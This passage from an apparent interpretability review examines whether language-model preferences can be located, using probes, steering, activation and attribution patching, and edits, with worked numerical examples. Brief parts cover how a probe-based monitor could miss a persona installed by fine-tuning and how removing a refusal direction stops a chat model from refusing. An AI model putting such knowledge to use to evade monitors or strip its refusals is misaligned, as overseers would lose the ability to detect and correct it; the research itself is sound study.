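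Jiang and colleagues conclude that this direction reflects the model's confidence in its own course of action and not how desirable a word is. They trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from lists. After training, the preferred word was the highest-scoring option in 36% of trials, up from 21%, but only where it appeared in the model's own answer. When the researchers raised the value of a word in the user's list, the model did not choose it more often. In almost the same test, steering Gemma's preference direction at an option's tokens does change which option the model takes.

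Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction that seems to combine "good" with "true". They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the direction along which its activations at layer 28 varied most. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's verdicts, and at 0.995 with a separate direction for true and false claims about the order of letters in the alphabet.

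Steering along this axis changed the model's factual answers and the reasoning it gave for them. When asked about toads and frogs, the model stressed their differences if steered towards "no" and their shared classification if steered towards "yes". It defended the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically by asserting that i comes before h. The axis looks more like agreement than preference. Steering shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". The null result is hard to interpret, though, because steering that boosts both fruits equally would favour neither.

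There may be no sharp boundary between what a model prefers and what it endorses or asserts. The probe that Gilg and colleagues fitted to task choices also separated true claims from false ones, and a liar persona reversed that separation. Perhaps these models use overlapping directions for what they choose, endorse and assert. If so, a developer who altered one might also alter the others.

A probe's perfect accuracy can be weak evidence that a model has a preference. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, had Gemma-2-9B choose a number from 1 to 3 to win that many points, while the prompt attached a stated degree of pain or pleasure to one of the numbers. A probe could tell pain prompts from pleasure prompts without error from the first two layers. Those layers are very early for something as complex as a valuation, and the probe may have detected the words "pain"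 and "pleasure", which appeared in the prompts. Simple word counts scored 0.741, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also fitted and scored their probes on the same prompts, which can inflate accuracy.

The interventions had small effects. The model's initial score for 2 exceeded its score for 3 by 1.25. The strongest steering along the pain–pleasure direction at layer 15 raised that margin by 0.94 or lowered it by 1.56. The same amount of steering along the direction that directly favours the token "2" over "3" moved it by about 50 or more. Removing the pain–pleasure direction at that layer lowered the margin by 0.125. The model avoided the painful option almost every time, so something in it connects described pain to its choice. But this direction seems mostly to represent what the prompt describes.

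| Study | What the direction predicts | What steering changes | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues | Which tasks the model chooses | Which task it chooses, on Gemma only | Valuation |
| Jiang and colleagues | Confidence and backtracking | Persistence, not the choice of an option | Estimate of success |
| Lu and colleagues | Support for claims, and their truth | Verdicts and the reasons given for them | Agreement |
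| Bianco and Shiller | Whether a prompt mentions pain or pleasure | The choice of number, slightly | Description |

### The model's preference or the persona's

Even if Gemma's direction is a valuation, it is unclear which character's valuation it is. Language models can play many characters, and the helpful assistant is only the default. Gilg and colleagues chose six others with differing preferences, including a mathematician, a strategist hungry for influence, a contrarian, a slacker and the sadist. They fitted a probe for each character and tested it on the rest. The average correlation across all pairs was about 0.44, well above zero but far below what a probe achieves on its own character. Each probe's predictions leaned towards the character it was fitted on. Fitting one probe on four characters instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation on a new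 character from 0.49 to 0.71.

Steering transferred across personas better than reading did. The direction from the Assistant gave near-complete control over Gemma's choices under every persona. In open-ended conversation, positive steering raised the evil persona's average evil rating from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's stayed at the bottom of the scale. This is good evidence that the direction amplifies whatever the current character favours and has no fixed content of its own.

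All of these characters came from prompts, and prompting may work through partly different mechanisms from training. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared values that models express unprompted with the same values when a prompt asks for them. The study found a direction under each condition for each of ten values from a standard psychological scheme, such as benevolence and power. The two sets of directions overlapped, and both affected the values that the models expressed. But the part specific to prompted values also strengthened instruction-following in general, even in translation and in attempts to make the model break its rules. A preference that appears when a user writes "you hate cheese" might therefore be a poor stand-in for one that training has built in.

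Results on characters trained into a model are mixed. For eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned to have a different personality, a probe from the original model predicted the new preferences better than the original model's preferences did. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, probes barely transferred between the sadist and the default Assistant. The Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe at 0.05 with the Assistant's, although each worked well on its own character.

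As a result, the paper's claim about sharing became more cautious. An earlier version called steering "a universal handle across personas". The October revision says that some preference information transfers across the prompted personas tested, but calls the overall picture inconclusive. It also suggests that Gemma may share one direction among its characters because it is a smaller model with less capacity, and that larger models may keep their characters' preferences more separate.

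Philosophers are similarly unsure what in a language model could have a mind. In an abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, Beckmann and Butlin name three leading candidates. One is the running instance of the model, and the other two are defined partly by the persona. Gilg and colleagues lean towards personas as the better candidates for having interests, because having interests seems to require broadly consistent preferences, which a model that can play both the Assistant and the sadist lacks.

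For alignment, it matters whose preference a developer has found. On Gemma, the direction tracks and influences the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. It would cover the rating-seeker if wanting high ratings is part of how the model plays the Assistant. It may not cover a character installed by further training, as the fine-tuned sadist shows, so a monitor built on the Assistant could miss such a character. None of these experiments tested whether the model itself has a preference about which character to play.

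## How attribution and patching locate a concept

Premise 2 requires a preference to sit in a part of the model small enough for existing methods to find. A probe shows where researchers can read the preference, which may not be where the model uses it. Researchers use activation patching to find the parts that a choice depends on. They replace activations one site at a time and measure how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates the results faster.

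### Replacing one activation

Take a prompt that offers a model a geometry proof as option A and a filing task as option B. One version begins "You enjoy geometry" and the other "You dislike geometry". Ideally the two have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the "enjoy" version and save its activations.
2. Run the "dislike" version and record a score for its answer.
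3. Run the "dislike" version again, but overwrite the activation at one site with the saved one. Later layers then compute from the new value.
4. Compare the new score with the old one.

The score is often a logit difference. Logits are the raw numbers that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" is the logarithm of the odds that the model answers A rather than B. Say this difference is 2 in the "enjoy" run, which means odds of about 7 to 1 for geometry, and −1 in the "dislike" run, which means nearly 3 to 1 for filing. If replacing the output of one attention head raises the score from −1 to 1.4, the normalised effect is

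(patched − original) / (saved run − original) = (1.4 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.8

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. The effect is below 0 if the patch pushes the choice the wrong way, and above 1 if it overshoots.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying the "dislike" activation into the "enjoy" run. The two tests can give different results when two heads carry the same information and later layers need only one of them. Restoring either head then brings the choice back, but disrupting only one doesn't change it.

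Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, tested the method on small transformers where the right answer was known. Each had 16 attention heads, and Asiaee fine-tuned only three, so any new behaviour had to come from those three. In the hardest version of the test, three decoy heads had activations that changed a lot but outputs with only 5% of the usual strength. Picking the heads whose activations had changed most gave an overlap of 0.48 with the true set, where 1 is a perfect match, while picking them by patching gave 0.80.

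### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Exact patching needs a separate run for every site, and a large model has millions of neurons. Attribution patching avoids most of those runs. Let M(a) be the score as a function of the activation a at one site, and let δ be the saved activation minus the current one. Then

true effect: Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate: Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in a changes. One backward pass, the same calculation developers use in training, produces the gradient at every site. Multiplying each site's gradient by the difference in a between the two runs gives an estimate of how much patching that site would change the score.

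The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose a site holds a single number a, the score is M(a) = 3a − 2a², and the patch moves a from 0 to 1. The score goes from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient is 3 − 4a, which is 3 at the start, so the estimate is 3 × 1 = 3. The estimate is too high because the score levels off and then falls. The next term in the expansion is half the second derivative times δ², or ½ × (−4) × 1 = −2. Adding it gives 3 − 2 = 1, which matches the true effect. The match is exact only because M has no higher-order terms, which a real network would have.

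Starting from the other run can even give the estimate the wrong sign. When a moves from 1 back to 0, the true effect is −1. The gradient at 1 is −1 and δ is −1, so the estimate is +1. A head that supports the choice of geometry would then appear to oppose it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the errors in attribution patching come mainly from the network downstream of the patched part, rather than from nonlinearity in the part itself, such as a neuron's activation function. The part's output passes through later attention heads and MLPs, which respond to it nonlinearly. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole path was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the part, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Corrections based on the curvature at the part left errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

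Zhang and Wang therefore compute the second-order term for the whole path, which takes one extra backward pass. They also use it to flag doubtful estimates, with the reliability score

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The score is the size of the second-order term relative to the estimate. In the first example above it is 2/3, well over the threshold of 0.3 at which they flag an estimate. On the small open model Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Out of 1,000 parts, a researcher would recheck 400, find about 144 with large errors and miss about 18 others.

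Such errors can hide an important part of a model. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. One attention head, which detects when a name has already appeared, had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Anyone who examined only the top 20 would have missed it. The reliability score flagged the head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

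The correction doesn't always help this much. When Zhang and Wang applied it in five small steps on the name task, the average error for the five most important parts of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 20% to under 4% of the range of true effects. On factual recall, the error only fell from 53% to 49%. On Pythia's version of the name task, a single large correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%.

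These tests changed single tokens, whereas a persona prompt can change several sentences and move the activations much further. In the toy example, moving a to 2 instead of 1 doubles the estimate to 6 but quadruples the second-order term to −8, so the true effect is −2. Attribution scores for a preference are therefore best used to shortlist candidates, which the researcher then tests by patching.

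Adding the scores of separate parts also does not necessarily give the effect of patching them together. Asiaee gives the example of a chain in which one part feeds a second, which feeds the output. If patching either part alone raises the score by 1, the sum is 2. But patching both raises it by only 1, because patching the second part overwrites the effect of patching the first.

### How the setup shapes the finding

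Patching can only detect what differs between the two runs. If a part has the same activation in both, δ is zero and replacing it changes nothing, however much the model relies on it. The choice of prompts therefore determines which aspect of a preference a researcher can find:

| What differs between the prompts | What a part with a large effect might carry |
|---|---|
| "Enjoy" or "dislike" before "geometry" | The preference, or just the instruction about it |
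| Geometry or history as option A | The subject of the task, or how favourable it is |
| The order of the same two tasks | The position of the preferred task |
| A real word or a random one | Anything the model needs to make sense of the prompt |

Gilg and colleagues used the third contrast on Gemma, and part of what they moved was a tendency to choose the second option, whatever it was. No single contrast isolates the preference. A part of the model that affects the choice under several contrasts is a better candidate, because subject matter, instructions and position are unlikely to produce the same pattern in all of them.

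The parts that patching locates also depend on the score. A part that raises the logits of "A" and "B" equally doesn't change the logit difference between them. The probability of "A" alone, however, would rise even if a part merely made the model answer with a letter instead of a sentence. If the score came from asking the model to rate geometry out of ten, patching might locate the parts that produce its stated preferences, which may not be the parts that produce its choices.

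Asiaee's experiments on Pythia-410M show how a patching score can mislead. Asiaee fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, then gave the tuned and original models the same text and copied activations from the tuned model into the original. Copying just 5 of 408 components recovered 93% of the gain in score. This doesn't show that those five components held new knowledge, because the score covered both the correct letter and the token that ends the answer, and the ending token accounted for 89% of the gain. The model had mostly learned to stop after one letter, and its accuracy had risen only from 22.7% to 23.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

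The same thing happened in part with biomedical questions. Five components recovered the full gain, but the tuned model answered "yes" to 99.7% of the questions. On maths problems with long written solutions, where stopping mattered little, five components recovered only 34% of the gain and sixteen recovered 69%. A preference score based on whole written answers could similarly measure their length or tone rather than the preference.

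The result also depends on token position. In Gemma, steering at the tasks' own tokens seems to have changed something closer to a valuation, while patching at the end of the user's message seems to have moved something closer to a finished decision. At the last layer and last position, the residual stream alone determines the next token. Replacing all of it therefore gives an effect of 1 for any behaviour measured on that token, which doesn't show how the model chose.

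### Where preference training acts

Developers often tune a model on pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better. Researchers can look for the parts of the model that changed its behaviour by patching between the versions from before and after tuning. They locate a tendency to produce the answers that people prefer, which is not quite the same as a preference of the model's own, such as a preference for geometry over filing.

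Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared Meta's Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 such pairs, some about helpfulness and some about avoiding harm. The score was the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Chaudhury copied activations from the tuned model into the base model one layer at a time. Copying middle-layer activations raised the score, while copying those from early or late layers had little effect. Copying random noise or the base model's own activations barely changed it.

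Chaudhury then tried to predict the gain on each pair from how far apart the two models' activations were at each of the 16 layers, using LASSO, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient. At layer 9, copying just the four strongest components of the tuned activations gave nearly the same average gain as copying all of them (161.6 against 160.3). Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localised in a few middle layers and a few directions.

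The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The coefficient at layer 8 is −0.18, so the gain was smaller where the two models differed more at that layer. We would expect the opposite if the difference at layer 8 produced the gain. Copying base activations into the tuned model at any one layer also changed the score very little. The tuned model could evidently still favour the preferred answers without its own activations at that layer, so a developer may not be able to remove a preference by editing one place.

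The paper's reporting is also inconsistent. It gives the share of variance in the four components as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. The text describes the tuning as supervised, but a figure labels it as direct preference optimisation, which trains on preferred and rejected answers. Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers only one pair of models and part of one dataset.

A broader comparison also found preference signals in the middle of the model, but it suggests that preference training has no single typical effect. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six training methods to three open models and fitted probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The probes did best in early-middle or middle-late layers. Two of the methods made the answers easier to separate and two had little effect.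 The other two, including direct preference optimisation, made them harder to separate on two of the three models. A developer who retrains a model may therefore have to locate the preference again. Because the study used probes, it shows where the signal can be read but not which parts of the model cause the behaviour.

### Where an effect passes through and where it starts

A part of a model can have a large effect under activation patching because it passes on a signal that earlier parts produced. Finding such a part is enough for steering, since a developer can intervene wherever the signal passes, but a weight edit may need to change the parameters that produce the signal.

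In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart by copying parameters instead of activations. They took the weights of one attention head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model, put them into the base model and ran both models on the same text. They then measured how far the copied weights restored an internal direction associated with the instruction. The tasks were easy to check, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas.

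For the capital-letters task on Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed to neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The researchers also traced back from the 20 top-ranked heads to the neurons feeding them. On average across the six tasks, weight patching had also found about 35% of these neurons. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons write the instruction's effect and middle heads gather and route it.

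If preferences work the same way, the site with the largest patching effect could be the wrong place for a lasting edit. But following an instruction to use capitals is much simpler than weighing up two tasks. The researchers also left out the other tasks in their benchmark because the directions they extracted for those were too weak to use, and the direction for a preference might be too weak as well.

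Weight patching is also slow. Testing every neuron in a 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days, while a gradient estimate took 28 seconds. The top 1,000 neurons from the estimate and the exact test overlapped by 80% in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest. Errors this large would matter a great deal for frontier models, which are far larger.

Asiaee also tested whether good patching sites are good places to train. With the same number of trainable parameters, small updates to the blocks that patching ranked highest gave slightly worse results on maths than updates to random blocks. They gave slightly better results on the other two subjects, but the difference was smaller than the variation between repeat runs. Earlier work on editing facts found that patching does not reliably identify the best layer to edit.

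### Neurons or directions

Researchers also disagree about which unit to patch. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic judged that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Most researchers turned to directions, including those that sparse autoencoders learn. In late 2026 several groups argued that the field had abandoned neurons too soon.

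Part of the dispute is about whether to describe a neuron by what activates it or by what it does. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by an activation that depends on the context. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, although the inputs look unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

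That figure depends on how accurately they could read what a neuron adds. They used the J-lens, a linear map that translates activations in the middle of a model into words. Researchers build it by averaging gradients over many token positions, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average. The lens is also a linear approximation to the later layers, so it may share some of the errors of attribution patching.

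Cammarata offers another reason why neurons can look less coherent than they are. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think that it combined unrelated things. Cammarata presents the 90% estimate as part of a working hypothesis, and the number depends on how one treats weak activations.

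Even if most neurons are readable, there may be too many of them to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. Using sparse autoencoders may not reduce that number, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons to be as sparse a basis as the features those autoencoders learn.

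A direction's effect can also change with the strength at which it is applied. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) deliberately trained a direction that steers a model towards a different behaviour at each of four strengths. A direction from an ordinary preference probe isn't trained to do this and need not do it, but testing it at one strength still can't establish what it does at another.

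The two views are compatible for many concepts, because a direction in the residual stream can be the sum of what many neurons add. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. A preference for geometry might likewise combine neurons for proofs, puzzles and what the current persona enjoys. That would fit Gilg and colleagues' finding that removing their preference direction barely changed Gemma's choices.

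In that case, the best unit would depend on the use. A monitor could read the sum with a single probe, but editing the weights would require finding enough of the contributing neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A preference added by fine-tuning might therefore depend on neurons that the model also needs for other functions, and editing those neurons could damage those functions too.

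## Why a located part may not do what its label says

Researchers could make Gemma choose either of two tasks nearly every time by steering along one direction. When they removed that direction, Gemma still made the same choice in at least 98% of pairs. So the steering result alone can't establish Premise 3, which requires a located part to do in ordinary operation what it did in the experiment.

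### Five claims about one part

A researcher who says that a direction "encodes the preference for geometry" may be making any of five claims:

1. A probe can decode the preference there.
2. Changing the activation there can produce the behaviour, so that the model picks geometry when it otherwise would not.
3. Removing the part abolishes the behaviour.
4. The model normally uses the part. In ordinary runs, a stronger preference changes the activation there, and that change affects the choice.
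5. It is the only part that does this.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) discusses work by Konrad and colleagues on a pretrained model in which a probe could detect the moral framing of a question. The framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts because its direction was nearly at right angles to the direction the verdicts depended on. Gemma's preference direction satisfies claim 2 but, so far, not claim 3.

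A part can satisfy claim 3 but not claim 4. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every text, and a later layer picks geometry when the sum of this output and a preference signal exceeds 6. With a preference signal of 2, the model picks geometry, but it stops if a researcher sets the neuron to zero. The neuron still doesn't carry the preference, because its output is the same whether or not the model likes the task. A part can also satisfy claim 4 but not claim 5. If two attention heads both pass the preference on, each satisfies claim 4, but neither satisfies claim 5.

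The claims don't form a ladder, though. A model may use a part whose removal changes nothing, because other parts take over.

### Dormant pathways

Researchers often patch only the component of an activation that lies along some direction. If a is the current activation, s is the one saved from another run and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

a + (v·s − v·a) v

Patching an activation along a direction v leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the intended effect through a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use.

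Their smallest example is a network that returns its input. It turns a number x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and then computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third number carries the signal from the input to the output. The first also tracks the input but is disconnected, meaning that nothing depends on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input.

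We now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mix of the disconnected number and the dormant one. The two runs differ along v by (5 − 1)/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the activations.

| Change to the run on 1 | The three numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Copy the third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Copy the first and second numbers in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
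| Copy only the mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Remove the mix | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

Patching the mix makes the network behave as though its input were 5, although copying both of the mixed numbers in full does not change the output. The difference in the disconnected number sets the size of the patch, which pushes the dormant number to a value it never otherwise takes. A probe along the mix would predict the input perfectly, and removing the mix reduces the output to 0. The mix therefore passes simple tests of the first three claims, even though the network's signal travels through the third number.

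Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the same name task as Zhang and Wang. The model relies on a signal about which name came first. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass this signal on and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. Patching along a trained direction inside the layer 8 MLP cut the logit difference in favour of the right name by 46.7%, whereas copying the MLP's whole activation raised it by 8%. Without its disconnected component, the direction cut the difference by only 13.5%. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect can hardly depend on what the MLP had learned.

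Such directions are probably common in MLPs. This MLP converts 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space can't affect its output, though activations there may still track the input. A direction trained in the residual stream did much better, cutting the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse most answers. It still cut the difference by 127.5% after the component that the relevant later heads ignore was removed. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, where Gemma's preference direction also lies.

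### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the test for an illusion can also flag the direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees carries the toy network's signal. They split this direction into a piece that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a piece that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the first piece alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas patching with the full direction moves it to 5.

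This counterexample works only if the piece keeps its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and patching along the rescaled piece moves the output all the way to 5. With rescaling, the mixed direction also passes, because the toy output depends on only one direction and both pieces point along it. The toy network is too small for this test to distinguish a good direction from a bad one.

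Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. But Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts usually contribute to one signal, so a single part can matter without changing the answer by itself. The average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and cutting that difference by 46.7% would leave odds of about 6 to 1, a large change in the model's confidence. In a second experiment, on facts such as where the Eiffel Tower is, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues are right that such a direction may work for no other fact. The name experiment is less open to this objection, because Makelov and colleagues tested that direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

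The rest of the dispute is about how to describe the network. One can also describe the toy network as computing x − x + x. The mix (1, 1, 0) carries one copy of the input, the opposite mix (1, −1, 0) carries another that cancels it, and the patch separates the two. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of this kind as a discovery about hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues find cancellation an unlikely explanation, partly because nearly every MLP between two communicating parts should contain such a pair, whatever its weights. The choice matters little for premise 3, because under either description the route has no net effect on the output in ordinary runs.

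### When a part does more than the whole

Suppose that copying a site's whole activation from an "enjoy geometry" prompt raises the score for geometry by 4, and that copying only the part along a trained direction raises it by 6. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole to first order, that is, when the score is treated as a linear function of the activation, as in attribution patching. To first order, then, copying the rest of the activation must lower the score by 2. The direction's larger effect therefore does not show that it isolates the preference and leaves out only noise.

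The −2 can arise without a mechanism that opposes geometry. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the two prompts differ only in the first, by 1, and the score is the sum of both numbers. Copying the whole activation adds (1, 0) and raises the score by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) adds about (0.85, 0.35) and raises the score by 1.2, because it also moves the second number, which was the same in both prompts. Patching the remainder adds (0.15, −0.35), which moves the second number down and lowers the score by 0.2. The dormant pathway is the extreme case, in which the score depends only on the second number. Copying the whole activation would then do nothing, but patching along a direction that mixes the two numbers would still raise the score.

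Training can select such directions, because its objective often rewards a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. They began at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. Directions trained by distributed alignment search with its usual cross-entropy objective had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Each model's median effect was 1.6 to 3 times that of the whole activation. They then trained again from the same initial directions and changed only the objective, to a squared error that penalizes any difference from the effect of replacing the prompt. The new directions' effects differed from that effect by a median of 3%, so the objective explains nearly all of the excess at this site.

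The objective also had a strong influence deeper in the network. There, the usual method had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Changing the target to each site's own whole-activation effect removed most of the excess. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review that contained the word "cherished". Copying the whole activation at that word in layer 10 had about 10% of the effect of replacing the prompt, while patching along the trained direction had 86%. Holding attention fixed after the patch reduced the direction's effect to 9%, so the direction had worked mostly by changing how much later heads attended to that word.

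Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any reported effect of a trained direction:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole activation at the same site, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Report the direction's effect as a multiple of that figure, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If copying the whole activation shows no effect but the direction does, don't count this as evidence that the model uses the site.

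They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The check needs only a few runs per pair of prompts, but it can miss a signal spread over three or more parts of a sentence. It also measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction has the right label. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful had a larger effect when patched than the whole activation did (140.7% versus 123.6%).

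Preference directions are less prone to this error than directions trained for their effect. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe to predict utilities, which doesn't reward control over the output. They did compare steering at 20 layers and choose the most effective one, but this selects for effect much less strongly than training a direction does. Steering itself is a larger concern because the researcher chooses its strength, unlike in patching, and can push an activation further than any prompt would. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied patching in models without assistant training, so their figures don't show how much of Gemma's response to steering comes from pushing activations that far.

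### Edits that work almost anywhere

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right place. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant with 1,024 attention heads. An existing method fits a probe to each head, picks the 16 heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and steers those heads towards truth. When Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of steering to 16 random heads, it worked far less well and often had no noticeable effect, which looked like strong evidence that the method had found the right heads.

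But the comparison was biased against the random heads. The method computes its steering directions from the same activations it uses to choose heads, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor direction. So Wang and Veitch used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At the 16 located heads, the trained edit worked about as well as adjusting all the heads' output weights, and it often worked just as well at 16 random heads.

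Editing sixteen heads at once might allow too much freedom, so a follow-up test edited 24 random heads one at a time. Editing any of five of these heads was as effective as the unrestricted adjustment, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. This can happen because every head adds to the residual stream and later layers receive the sum, whichever head contributed to it, so a trained edit can affect later layers through almost any head.

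The heads that the probe located still did slightly better on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers. They may therefore have more to do with the information stored in the model than with the text it writes. But the success of an edit to those heads was little or no evidence that truthfulness was located in them. To show that a preference is located at one site, a researcher who changes it by training an edit there would also need to show that equally well-trained edits fail elsewhere.

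### Parts that make up for a loss

Removing an important part can also make it look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it recalled facts, replacing each layer's output with its output from other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the right answer, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top-scoring answer, lowered it less. These responses were strongest when a middle layer was removed, and together they made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the answer's score.

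If an attention layer adds 10 to the score for geometry in the intact model, removing it might lower the final score by only 3, because later layers can compensate. The 10 is the layer's direct effect and the 3 is its total effect. McGrath and colleagues found that the two were poorly correlated in all but the late layers. They warn that a small drop after removal doesn't show that a part is unimportant, and that models may even compensate more for the loss of more important parts. They don't know why models learn to compensate. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, but the model in this study was trained without it.

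Layers also counteract one another when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. Doubling one layer's contribution in Llama-3.1-8B made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution could make the next layer add some of it back, most clearly in early layers.

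The next layer reversed the change only along some directions. Along those, its response was about −1 times the change, so if one layer added 3, the next subtracted 3. Along others it was about +0.5, so an addition of 3 became 4.5. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones, though they have not tested this directly. If they are right, a probe at a single layer might detect a preference that the next layer removes. Steering might also have to be unusually strong to overcome the correction, which would make its effects a worse guide to how the model normally works.

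Compensation could explain why Gemma's choices survived the removal of its preference direction. But the direction might also be one of several that already carried the preference, or the model might not normally use it. To test for compensation, researchers could compare the later layers' contributions before and after the removal. If those layers contribute more to the original choice once the direction is gone, they are compensating. If their contributions stay the same and the choice survives, compensation is not the explanation.

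### Refusal and the judgement of harm

A part can be important to the model and still have the wrong label. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. It is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) recounts a 2025 report by Zhao and colleagues that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. This suggests that the direction is not the model's judgement of harm, even though it separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

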